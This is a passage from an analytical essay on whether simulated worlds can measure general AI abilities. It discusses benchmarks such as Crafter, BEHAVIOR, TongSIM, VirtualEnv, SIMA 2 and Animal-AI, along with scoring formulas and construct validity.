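| Virtual preschool | Understanding what others believe | Sam sees Ben put a ball in the red box and leaves. Ben moves it to the blue box. Say where Sam thinks it is |
| Robot preschool | Sense of one's own body | After a teacher has posed the robot, stand up normally and then return to the pose |
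| Robot preschool | Memory for events | Recall moments of unusually large or small reward better than random moments |

An examiner can pose the ball task in text, describing the scene in three sentences and asking the question in a fourth. But the written version gives the agent all the relevant facts. In a virtual room, the agent has to notice for itself that Sam left before Ben moved the ball, and it may miss this if it is looking at the blocks.

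In a 2008 blog post, *AGI Intelligence Testing*, Goertzel wrote that the preschool tests were for systems controlling agents in 3D worlds, physical or virtual, and that systems taught purely through text might need a qualitatively different kind of test. Adams and colleagues made the preschool only one of seven scenarios. In another, the AI works through a grade-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as children, without needing a body.

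The reviewer in *Paper Summary* complained that the preschool took language for granted. Its tests included speaking on a subject and reviewing a piece of music, and the reviewer thought researchers would have to solve language acquisition before any of this could begin. But language turned out not to be the main obstacle. Language models could already discuss a subject at length when Nasiriany and colleagues' best robot policy still failed more than half of its attempts at single-skill kitchen tasks. Adams and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. They noted that some approaches to AGI start with perception and movement and others with language and inference, and they chose not to build either order into their roadmap.

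### What AI achieved without a simulated body

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that a 3D world tests only part of general intelligence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had settled a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The system proved that a fluid starting at rest under a smooth force can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, took another 17 hours. The agents' tools included a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code.

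Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, from the same month, describes work that was as much programming as mathematics. Claude, the company's language model, took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but according to Anthropic's technical report, they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond a one-line statement of the goal.

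A household simulator can't test whether an agent can write a mathematical proof, because the agent can open a cabinet or slice an apple but has no action for stating a lemma. A designer could add a virtual desk and keyboard, but that would only be a slower way to give a text test.

The results weaken the grounding argument less than they might seem to. Kiela and colleagues worried about the circularity of defining words only through other words, which causes the least trouble in mathematics, where terms are defined that way. Their claim was about ordinary language, and a proof about prime numbers is weak evidence on whether a system knows what bumping into a wall involves. A defender of text could point out that people with bodies wrote the training text, so it contains a good deal of second-hand experience. But the results do rule out the stronger claim that an AI must master a child's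 physical world before it can do advanced intellectual work. An evaluator in 2026 who relied only on 3D worlds would have badly underestimated the best systems.

### Where perception lags

Evidence from vision supports the opposite conclusion. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, some text only and others with pictures. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

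People and models did best on different kinds of questions. In a trial of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%). The models showed the opposite pattern, with 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and rule-following, although these percentages aren't comparable with people's because they come from a smaller set of questions. Among narrower categories, logical deduction was the hardest for people, but the models almost always got it right.

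More reasoning did little to improve the models' performance on vision questions. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four close variants and counted a family as passed only if a model answered all four correctly on four attempts each. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its pass rate rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had misread the picture at the start, because any further reasoning would be about the wrong scene.

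The 73% figure needs some care because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development, and 58% of the final questions included an image. A language model also sorted the errors by cause, though a second one produced nearly the same share (72%). The gap varies a lot between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best overall, passed 90.2% of the vision families and 98.3% of those in mathematics and rule-following, so the lag in vision may not last.

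*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) found a much larger deficit. It kept only picture questions that three people had independently answered correctly, then removed those that models had already mastered. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions within three tries, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. GPT-6 Astra got 96.8% right on a single try on Humanity's First Exam, though many of those questions had no picture. Because the questions were so heavily selected, neither score is a good estimate of how often a model would misread an ordinary kitchen.

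I don't think these results are enough to support the grounding argument, even though the models learned from text and images without having a body.

Su and colleagues say that a model's failures on their test show a gap but not its cause, and a shortage of interaction is only one possible cause.

Both tests also used still pictures, so an evaluator can detect weak perception without building a 3D world. A 3D world adds the chance to look again. Of the failures that Kelly and colleagues analysed, 16% involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, such as one key in a bunch on a ring. A model with a single picture has to guess, but an agent in a simulated kitchen could walk around the counter or spread the keys out, and the evaluator could see whether it does.

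### What "holistic" can mean

Adams and colleagues hoped that their roadmap would lead to "holistic, complex challenges" for AI. In a 3D test, "holistic" could mean that the test covers all of general intelligence, or only that each task requires several abilities to work together. The mathematical results rule out the first meaning.

Peng and colleagues, who designed the Tong Test, hold that only a world of physical and social interaction can adequately assess human-like abilities such as common sense. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023), Goertzel called the test fairly reasonable, but said it tests "human-capable AGI" and "not AGI in general". Goertzel also doubted that any single test could be conclusive even for human-like intelligence, which has many dimensions, and recommended treating such platforms as useful tools rather than definitive measures.

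The roadmap by Adams and colleagues gives a rough way to see what a household simulator covers. It lists 14 areas of human competence, with several abilities under each. A good simulator can test many of them, including navigation, tool use, physical reasoning, planning, cooperation and counting visible objects. The list also includes smell and taste, but DeepMind Lab, for example, sends its agents only images, rewards and optional data on depth and velocity. The list itself is incomplete. Its entries on quantity stop at arithmetic with small numbers and measurement with simple tools, so an agent could master all of them and still be unable to follow a page of the Navier–Stokes proof.

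Adams and colleagues warn that evaluators who start from an environment tend to choose tasks that suit its limitations. They recommend first surveying a wide range of abilities, then designing tasks to test them. More recent proposals also start from abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people, with no 3D world, and found that the AI systems of the time could solve roughly half of them. *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, argues that existing efforts still don't cover all of human cognition and proposes a taxonomy of what to test.

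If general AI were evaluated with several separate tests, a 3D world would test how an agent searches, moves and handles objects, while written tests would cover mathematics, programming and long documents. But separate tests can't show whether an agent can use its abilities together, as it must to spot a half-hidden cup, work out how to reach it and change the plan when the cabinet door sticks.

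## Perception, planning and adaptation tested in one world

An agent that fetches a half-hidden cup from behind a sticking door has to see, plan and adapt. According to premise 3, a single simulated world can test all three abilities with tasks like this. But a world built for this purpose may still leave one ability untested, for example because the agent has practised every chore beforehand. Even if the world requires all three, the score may not show which of them the agent has.

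### Crafter

One of the clearest attempts to test many abilities in a single game is Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft and introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021). Under the recommended protocol, testing one learning method on the Atari suite of about 54 console games took over 2,000 days of graphics-card time, whereas Crafter gives an agent a million steps in one world.

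The player has to find food and water, sleep somewhere safe and fight off zombies. Along the way it can unlock 22 achievements, which range from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. The agent's only input is a 64-by-64-pixel image that shows the few cells around the player and, underneath, the player's health, food and tools, so the agent has to read even its inventory from the image. Planning matters because the achievements depend on one another. A diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe. Adaptation matters because an algorithm builds a new map for every episode, which makes memorized routes useless.

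Hafner combines the 22 success rates into one score:

S = exp( (1/22) · Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i at least once. The formula is close to a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole score to zero.

Suppose one agent unlocks 11 achievements in every episode and never unlocks the other 11. Its score is √101 − 1, or about 9. Another agent unlocks each of the 22 achievements in half of its episodes and scores 50. Both agents have an average success rate of 50%.

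Hafner reasons that finding a first diamond is a bigger step than getting slightly better at chopping wood. Going from 0% to 1% on diamonds multiplies 1 + S by about 1.032, while going from 90% to 95% on wood multiplies it by only 1.002. However, the penalty for gaps depends on the scale used for success rates. If they ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, the same formula would give the specialist 0.41, equivalent to 41 instead of 9 on the 0 to 100 scale.

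Human experts scored 50.5. The best agent in the 2021 paper, DreamerV2, scored 10.0, and an agent that acted at random scored 1.6. Of two standard learning algorithms, Rainbow collected more reward than PPO (5.0 against 4.2) but had a lower score (4.3 against 4.6), although the difference in reward is within the margin of error.

The success rates cover every episode from the start of training, so a slow learner scores lower than a fast one even if both end up equally good. That makes Crafter partly a test of learning efficiency, which Chollet considers the core of intelligence. But it requires only modest adaptation, because only the maps change, not the rules. Crafter also shows that a two-dimensional world can test all three abilities together.

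### Household chores in BEHAVIOR

In a 3D household, the agent also has to steer a body and grip objects. BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of 1,000 everyday activities in a simulator that models liquids, soft objects and changes such as cooking. The yearly BEHAVIOR Challenge uses part of the collection. The 2026 challenge had 100 tasks in seven house-sized scenes, and its organizers describe it as a test of whether agents can combine reasoning, long-distance navigation and two-handed manipulation. People who steered the robot remotely averaged about six minutes per task. The longest task allows roughly 39,000 steps, compared with 1,000 in ALFRED.

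The organizers write each goal as a set of logical conditions, and some goals allow more than one solution. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) ranks entries by Q-score, which takes the solution that the agent came closest to:

Q = the largest value, over all allowed solutions, of (conditions met ÷ conditions required)

Suppose four cups may go either all in the cabinet or all on the shelf. An agent that leaves three in the cabinet and one on the shelf scores 0.75.

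Scores rose sharply within a year. In 2025, the winning team, Robot Learning Collective, had a mean Q-score of 0.260 and fully completed 12.4% of its attempts. Four of the 18 entries scored zero. In 2026, the winner scored 0.683 and completed 48.2%, even though the time limit had fallen from twice the average human time to one and a half times. The 50 new tasks don't explain the improvement, because the system that came second with 0.615 scored 0.588 on the original 50 tasks in its team's own evaluation (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*).

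The same Q-score can result from quite different behaviour. In results on the public test cases from *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), one system scored 0.700 both on cooking a frozen pie and on tidying a bathroom. It completed the pie task in seven of ten attempts, so the other three must have scored zero. It completed the bathroom task in only two of ten, so the eight incomplete attempts met about 62% of the conditions on average.

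These results are impressive, but they show less about adaptation than the variety of tasks suggests. He and colleagues trained their system on 20,000 recorded demonstrations, 200 for each of the 100 test tasks, and the system receives the number of the task it is about to do. Seventeen of the tasks start in the same kitchen with similar opening camera images, so the team trained 17 sets of add-on weights and assigned those tasks to different sets. They also trained add-ons for picking, placing, opening and closing, and used the demonstrations to derive rules for when the gripper should stay open.

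The organizers keep some cases of each task hidden until the end, but scores on these have been close to scores on the public cases. Robot Learning Collective reported a minimal gap between the two in 2025, and He and colleagues' scores differed by 0.002. In Chollet's terms, the challenge tests local generalization, because the tasks are familiar and only the particular cases are new.

One of He and colleagues' experiments also suggests that an agent that has seen a chore 200 times may not need to work out the order of the steps. They divided each task into 5 to 15 stages of equal length and gave the policy the current stage as an input. An earlier version of the system scored 0.494 when a separate network estimated the stage from recent images, and 0.480 when a clock advanced the stage at a fixed pace. The policy still reacted to its camera images, but following a timetable worked nearly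 as well as tracking actual progress.

The system is unreliable. When He and colleagues kept only the best result for each test case across all their past evaluations, full success rose from 40.9% to 79.5%, so some version of their system had solved nearly four fifths of the cases at least once. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbids entries assembled this way and allows one attempt per case.

General-purpose models have become competitive too. He and colleagues report that an agent from SenseNova and others, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 37% of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each. It first condensed demonstrations into a fixed package of notes. Preparation and execution together averaged over 400 minutes and 70 million tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) per task. BEHAVIOR's time limit counts simulated time, which does not pass while an agent thinks, so the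 agent can take minutes between movements.

### Language models in virtual homes

Some other household tests give a language model only a prompt, with no demonstrations. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), who include three designers of the Tong Test, present one such test in *TongSIM*, a paper on a platform of the same name with 115 indoor scenes and a virtual town. They ran 17 models on eight household tasks inspired by child psychology. At each step, the model receives images and a description of the scene, reasons in words and issues commands to a virtual character.

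| Task | Best score out of 100 | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing gifts | 69.1 | GPT-5 |
| Counting objects | 54.0 | o3 |
| Setting a table | 28.7 | GPT-5 |
| Tidying a room | 23.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Building with blocks | 12.5 | Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro |
| Packing luggage | 12.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 8.0 | Grok 3 |
| Working out what buttons do | 5.0 | Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro |

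Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 24.5, and about three fifths of its points came from gifts and counting. Sun and colleagues conclude that spatial reasoning and planning how to handle objects were the models' weakest areas. All 17 models are at least a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of how GPT-6 or Gemini 4 would do.

Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an overlapping test, also built in the commercial game engine Unreal Engine 5. Its eight tasks cover skills expected of children aged five to six, and people can do them in virtual reality for comparison. The team ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen and Doubao 10 to 15 times on each task. The models chose gifts fairly well but did badly at puzzles and cleaning a room.

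The two studies' results differ where they should match. Peng and colleagues report scores of nearly 30 out of 100 for understanding buttons, a task on which none of Sun and colleagues' 17 models scored above 5. GPT-4o led the smaller study on five of eight tasks, but in the larger one it averaged lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao. The teams may have used different prompts, scoring rules or versions of the models. Whatever the reason, a "cognitive age" derived from such scores would depend heavily on the details of the test.

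In *VirtualEnv*, Swain, Han and colleagues (2026) found much higher success rates when they tested eight language models on five chores on another Unreal Engine 5 platform. Rates ranged from 40%, for Llama 4 searching for an object, to 93%, for Claude 3 Opus cleaning a room with several agents working together. The platform also has escape rooms at four levels of difficulty, the hardest with a misleading clue, but the published success rates cover only the chores.

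Searching was the hardest chore for every model. Even Claude 3 Opus found the object only 70% of the time, compared with 88% for turning on and watching television. Swain and colleagues sorted the failures by type:

- In 30.4% of failures, the agent kept revisiting the same rooms.
- In 18.5%, it pursued an object that didn't exist.
- In 15.2%, it was wrong about an object's state, such as whether a door was open.
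- In 14.1%, several agents failed to coordinate.
- In 12.0%, it tried a physically impossible sequence of actions.
- In 9.8%, it confused objects that looked alike.

Most of these are failures of memory, search or planning, and only the last is clearly a failure of vision.

Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 92% of attempts to clean a room in Swain and colleagues' VirtualEnv test and scored 22.8 out of 100 for tidying a room in Sun and colleagues' TongSIM test. The chores aren't identical, VirtualEnv used a team of agents, and one figure is a success rate while the other is a graded score. Still, neither figure measures how well the model tidies rooms in general.

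### Adaptation to new levels and new games

In most of these household tests, the agent knows in advance how the world works. Cups stay where it puts them, and doors open in the usual way. Adaptation needs separate tests, and the simplest kind puts the agent in a level it hasn't trained on. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, evaluators can train an agent on some of the generated floors and test it on others, though Chollet counts this as only local generalization.

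DeepMind's XLand changes the task as well. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes this line of work as using a broad distribution of generated tasks that share underlying principles. A 2023 version included tasks with hidden rules, so the agent had to experiment to work out some of what was going on.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), including Chollet, object in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* that such tests mostly measure how well an agent performs after a change, not how it reached that performance. They want to measure how an agent builds and revises its model of an unfamiliar world. They propose games whose rules, objects or aims are unknown at the start and may change during play. The games must be easy for ordinary people to learn, partly so that agents can be compared with human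 learners. New games must be added continually, because a game is no longer novel once agents have played it.

The proposed measurements track learning over time. An evaluator can allow a fixed number of attempts and record the result, or count how many plays an agent needs to reach the average human level. How an agent explores is also informative. In one earlier experiment, people went straight to the objects from which they could learn something about the rules, while a standard learning algorithm wandered all over the screen.

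An evaluator can also test directly what the agent has learned. In AutumnBench, one of Ying and colleagues' examples, an agent first plays freely in a small grid world with no goal or reward. It might discover that adding a grey block makes a balloon sink. In the test phase, it has to fill in a hidden frame, spot a frame that breaks the rules or plan a way to reach a goal. An agent that understood the game should notice the error if the balloon rises when a block lands on it.

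ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, takes a similar approach. It gives players no instructions and doesn't tell them how to win. In one game, players slide rows of coloured tiles sideways and have to discover that the aim is to line up the cells that match a single cell at the bottom of the screen. Like AutumnBench and Crafter, it is two-dimensional. These games make perception easy on purpose, so a player who fails probably hasn't worked out the rules. They test adaptation more precisely than a kitchen does, but they leave out most of what a kitchen tests.

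Ying and colleagues assume that fast adaptation depends on an internal model of the world, but they acknowledge that a system might conceivably adapt well without one. A learning curve is still informative, whatever mechanism produced it.

### SIMA 2 in games it had never seen

The most ambitious 3D test of adaptation so far uses commercial video games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays them by watching the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. The team built it from a small Gemini model and trained it first on recordings of people playing, then with reinforcement learning. In the games it trained on, it completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players.

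To test adaptation, the team chose two games that neither SIMA 1 nor SIMA 2 had trained on: ASKA, a Viking survival game that became available in 2024, and Minecraft, where the agents were tested on 50 kinds of task. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by over 10 percentage points in each game. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 succeeded at least sometimes on 26 of the 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 did so on only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

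SIMA 2 had not been trained to play Minecraft, but Gemini had already learned about the game from the large amount of writing about it on the web. The team chose Minecraft partly to see whether that knowledge would help. ASKA is the better test of novelty because less had been written about it, although its menus, tools and campfires resemble those of the training games.

The human comparison was difficult because people learned the games so quickly. The team recruited people who played video games but had never tried ASKA or Minecraft, and within two or three tasks they had picked up the mechanics and the layout. The team therefore used only first attempts, on a subset of tasks, which succeeded about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. By that standard, the team judges that SIMA 2's performance in its first encounter with a game is approaching a person's. But Ying and colleagues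 want to measure the rapid improvement that the team set aside, and a comparison of fifth attempts might look very different.

SIMA 2 can improve through practice, but more slowly than the human newcomers, who learned as they played. In ASKA, the team had a Gemini model score videos of the agent's attempts, then retrained the agent on the results. Over several rounds, its score on every task in a fixed set rose above 50 out of 100, the threshold for success. The scoring model came from the same family as the agent, though the team had calibrated it against human preferences.

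SIMA 2 also navigated to landmarks in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a learned world model. The team reports no success rates, so the examples show that the agent can sometimes handle such scenes, but not how often.

### Supplied object lists and ready-made actions

A simulator can remove the very difficulty that a test is supposed to measure, as ALFRED does for grasping with its "pickup" command. The newer platforms differ a great deal in how much they do for the agent:

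| Test | What the agent receives | What the agent controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crafter | A small image | 17 commands, including one for each tool |
| BEHAVIOR 2026 | Camera images, depth and the robot's own joint positions | Movements of the base, torso, arms and grippers |
| TongSIM household tasks | Images and a list of objects with details such as name, colour and position | Commands such as "pick up" |
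| VirtualEnv | Images and a graph of objects and their relations | Commands such as "walk to" and "open" |
| SIMA 2 | Video of the game screen | Keyboard and mouse |

TongSIM and VirtualEnv both identify objects and carry out grasps for the agent, so their tests can support conclusions about planning and search, but only weak ones about vision and none about motor control. Peng and colleagues attribute some of their models' failures to poor motor coordination. But they had given the models separate perception and action modules, so a clumsy module, rather than the model itself, could have caused those failures.

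Abi Raad and colleagues designed the SIMA project to avoid this problem. Their agents get no internal game state, no special commands and no pause to think. SIMA Team report that under those conditions, Gemini models without SIMA's training had success rates of only 3.2% for the small model and 7.0% for the larger Gemini Pro, despite considerable work on the prompts. The games are too different from VirtualEnv's chores for a direct comparison with the 92% that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved there, but much of the gap is probably due to the interface, since a person would also struggle to play a fast game by writing out keystrokes.

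Extra information doesn't guarantee a good score either. In 2025, BEHAVIOR had a separate track for entries that used privileged information from the simulator. Only three teams entered it, and the best finished fifth overall, with a Q-score of 0.095 against the winner's 0.260. Knowing exactly where a cup is doesn't help much if the robot can't hold it. The 2026 challenge dropped this track and restricted every entry to the robot's own sensors.

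Ready-made actions are reasonable when the evaluator only wants to test planning. If the simulator lifts the blocks, a weak grip can't be why a model builds the wrong tower. But success on such a test doesn't show that an agent can see, plan and act.

### A failure with several possible causes

Removing these aids makes it harder to tell what went wrong. Suppose an agent perceives the scene correctly in 80% of attempts, forms a workable plan in 80% and carries it out in 75%, and that success at each step is independent of the others. It completes 48% of its tasks, almost exactly the rate of BEHAVIOR's 2026 winner. An agent that sees and plans perfectly but drops things in 52% of its attempts also completes 48%. The two agents need different improvements, but an evaluator couldn't tell which from the overall score alone.

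Partial credit helps somewhat in finding why an agent failed, as does sorting failures by type, though the types don't always identify a cause. An agent that pursues an object that doesn't exist may have misread an image or forgotten what it saw. Evaluators can also score parts of a single task separately. In a seating test that Sun and colleagues describe, an agent interviews virtual guests, explores the room and then decides who should sit where. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 40.6% of the preferences that depended on the room, 56.2% of the social ones and 85.7% of those about avoiding conflicts.

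An evaluator can also run the same chore repeatedly and switch the aids on one at a time. A simulator suits this experiment because it can restore exactly the same kitchen for each run. If a list of objects raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, perception was a major obstacle. If a correct plan adds almost nothing, the agent may already plan well enough, or it may be unable to use the plan until it can see the objects, so the evaluator should test combinations of aids as well.

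The most direct approach is to test skills one by one, as the Animal-AI tests do for abilities studied in animals. Two recent examples come from household robotics. Behavior-Skill tests 34 categories of skill, each from a saved point partway through a chore. ManiUnit does something similar and also shifts the robot's starting position or joints to see how easily a skill fails.

However, testing skills separately can miss problems that arise when a robot combines them. In experiments by Rui and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, an AI agent chained together separately learned robot skills on BEHAVIOR tasks. A robot could finish one skill successfully but end up in a position from which the next one didn't work. For instance, it might open a cabinet but stop too close to the door to reach inside. Both skills could pass separate tests from well-chosen starting points, and the fault would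 appear only when the robot attempted the whole chore.

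## From task scores to abilities

Premise 4 is that scores in simulated worlds reveal underlying abilities, not just skill at the particular tests. An evaluator who says that a robot plans well, or that it understands that a cup in a closed cabinet still exists, needs some reason to think that this ability produced the robot's score.

### Why a success rate isn't enough

Raji and colleagues criticized general benchmarks for poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the ability they claim to. A vocabulary test in tiny print has the same fault, because some people will fail it due to poor eyesight. It may still give each person the same score every time, so consistent scores don't show that a test is valid.

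*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in a 3D arena where food disappears behind one of three walls and the agent has to reach it over a ramp. The agent needs to understand that the food still exists, remember which wall it is behind and find a way there, so a failure could have several causes. Success can also mislead. For example, if food rolls to the left behind a screen, an agent may find it only because its training happened to reward going forwards and then turning left.

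A simulator helps because the tester can look up the true state of the world and rerun a scene with one thing changed. Such reruns are hard to do outdoors, where traffic differs from one foggy morning to the next.

### One street in different weather

Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, used this kind of control to test software that tracks cars in video, which means drawing a box around each car and keeping the same label on it from frame to frame. They started from KITTI, a benchmark filmed from a car driving around Karlsruhe, mostly in sunshine, and rebuilt five of its videos in the Unity engine. They took the positions of the cars and the camera from laser scans and GPS records, and placed trees, buildings and side roads by hand. Each virtual world took about one person-day. They then rendered every scene again with a single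 change to the weather, the light or the camera angle, and called the collection Virtual KITTI.

The first test was whether the unaltered clones could stand in for the real videos. The main score starts at 100% and falls with every missed car, false alarm and mixed-up label. One tracker, DP-MCF, averaged 81.7% on the real videos and 82.2% on the clones. The other, MDP, averaged 85.9% and 86.0%. The scores for each video and its clone differed by at most 1.5 points.

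The match between tracker scores on the real videos and their clones is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team searched for tracker settings that gave each pair of videos high scores with a small gap between them. The match therefore shows that such settings exist, which is also how *Virtual KITTI 2* (2020) describes its repeat of the experiment. Other measures agreed less well. The DP-MCF tracker followed 73.9% of the cars for most of their time on screen in the real videos, but only 63.9% in the clones. Gaidon and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to inconsistent labelling of mostly hidden cars in the real videos.

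The changes had very different effects, given here in percentage points:

| Change to the clone | DP-MCF | MDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overcast sky | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Morning light | −2.8 | −5.1 |
| Camera turned 15° right | −2.9 | −5.9 |
| Sunset | −6.8 | −6.3 |
| Rain | −7.8 | −12.0 |
| Camera turned 15° left | −8.1 | −4.5 |
| Fog | −45.2 | −57.4 |

Fog also reverses the ranking. MDP is 3.8 points ahead in clear weather, but in fog it scores 28.6% and DP-MCF 37.0%. Both trackers did worse in fog because they missed more cars. The share of actual cars they found fell by 43 points for DP-MCF and 54 for MDP, while the share of reported cars that really were cars hardly changed.

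These effects could still be partly artificial. The fog comes from a formula, the rain leaves out the way drops bend light, and the team had no real footage of the same streets in fog for comparison. In *Virtual KITTI 2*, changes in lighting mattered less than in the original version, so some of the original effect probably came from the graphics. Tracking is also an easy case for this method, since the traffic moves the same way whatever the tracker does. When an agent acts, one small change at the start can alter the rest of the episode, so the tester has to compare averages over many runs.

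### Hidden food in Animal-AI

Psychologists who study animals can't ask a crow what it knows, so they design experiments that rule out other explanations for its success. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) lists three principles behind such experiments. The animal must already have the basic skills and motivation needed to attempt the task, such as being able to move around and wanting food. The task must be impossible to do reliably without the ability under study. And the experimenter must remove or control any other way to succeed, such as following the smell of food through a maze.

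Animal-AI rebuilds these experiments in a small fenced arena made with Unity. The agent is a ball that can move forwards and backwards and turn. Green and yellow spheres serve as food, and red ones are harmful. Designers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable blocks, or turn off the lights temporarily.

One of the tests is for object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. It is based on an experiment with apes, in which the experimenter hides food under one of three cups and the ape gets one choice. In the virtual version, a green sphere drops behind a barrier at one of the hiding places while the agent watches. The agent then has to cross a ramp to reach it, sometimes avoiding lava on the way. An agent that takes the wrong ramp can't get back, so with three places to choose from, guessing works about a third of the time.

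Burden and colleagues used a battery with 359 versions of this task in which the food is hidden and 239 control versions in which it stays visible, for instance through a transparent barrier. Suppose an agent gets the food in 90% of the control versions but only 33% of the others. It can evidently see the food, climb the ramp and avoid the lava, so it probably loses track of the food once it is hidden. An agent that scores 33% on both may be bad at ramps, so its scores don't show whether it has object permanence. If an agent scores well with hidden food after a short wait but worse after a long one, poor memory is a better explanation than a lack of object permanence.

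An agent could score highly on both versions by following a rule such as "go to where the food was last visible". That rule always works in the cup task because the food vanishes at its hiding place. Another Animal-AI task is harder to pass this way. The lights go out while the food is still in view, and the food then rolls behind a wall in the dark, away from where the agent last saw it.

### Children, trained agents and language models

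The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, used 300 tasks with three variants each. The tasks had ten levels, from fetching food in an open arena to using blocks as tools. More than 60 teams entered. The teams knew which objects could appear but didn't see the tasks.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's agents on 40 of the tasks. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The best agent earned 49%. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels, which involve fetching food and choosing between rewards, and the children did significantly better on the other eight. Both did poorly at using tools. The children had twice as much time, to allow for slower reactions, but the researchers had already removed agents that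 failed at least two of the four easiest tasks. This favoured the agents, though the same rule applied to the children.

A control that repeated one simple navigation task with oddly coloured walls, floor and ceiling was more revealing than the averages. The new colours made a large difference to the agents' performance, while the children coped with such changes. The agents had apparently learned to rely partly on colours that had nothing to do with finding food.

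Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025), in a later paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, trained two standard learning algorithms on a course that included one variant of every task in the competition. Despite this advantage, Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th out of 64, two places ahead of a hand-written program that steers towards food. PPO would have come 61st, one place behind an agent that acted at random. But the 2019 winner was a customized version of PPO, which its developer had trained for nearly three times as long on a different course. A poor result for one trained agent is therefore weak evidence about what its algorithm can learn.

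*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the same arena. A model received an image, wrote a short script such as "turn 90 degrees" or "go 10 steps", then received a new image. Each model tried the 40 tasks three times. The models completed some tasks on the first two levels and only a few after that. They did worse than the children throughout and did not beat the ten best agents from the competition on any level. Adding a worked example to the prompt made no clear difference on the first three levels.

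The results are poor evidence about object permanence or causal reasoning, because the models struggled to steer. They often lined up almost correctly with the food and went past it. The prompt told them not to turn by less than 25 degrees, so correcting their aim by 6 degrees took two turns, such as 36 degrees one way and 30 back. They also had at most 30 scripts per task and saw nothing while a script was running, so a model that turned around could miss food off to one side. Mecattaf and colleagues accept that steering may have been harder than the reasoning on some tasks. All three models are also more than two years old, and today's models may do much better.

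### Estimating two abilities at once

Since most tasks need several abilities, researchers have to work backwards from results on many different tasks. Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A test-taker whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together from a table of which test-takers succeeded at which tasks. More complex versions estimate several abilities for each test-taker. Burden and colleagues object that the estimates depend on the population of test-takers, so a system's estimated ability can change when other systems join the comparison. This is awkward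 in AI, where new systems appear often.

One proposed alternative is the "measurement layout". The tester describes the demands of each task in advance, such as how far away the food is, and specifies how those demands and the agent's abilities together determine success. A Bayesian calculation then starts with a wide range of possible abilities and narrows it using the agent's results. This works for a single agent, without a population for comparison.

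For the simplest Animal-AI tasks, the layout has two abilities, navigation (N) and vision (V). Leaving out some smaller terms, the chance of success is:

P = σ(N − d) × σ(V − s)

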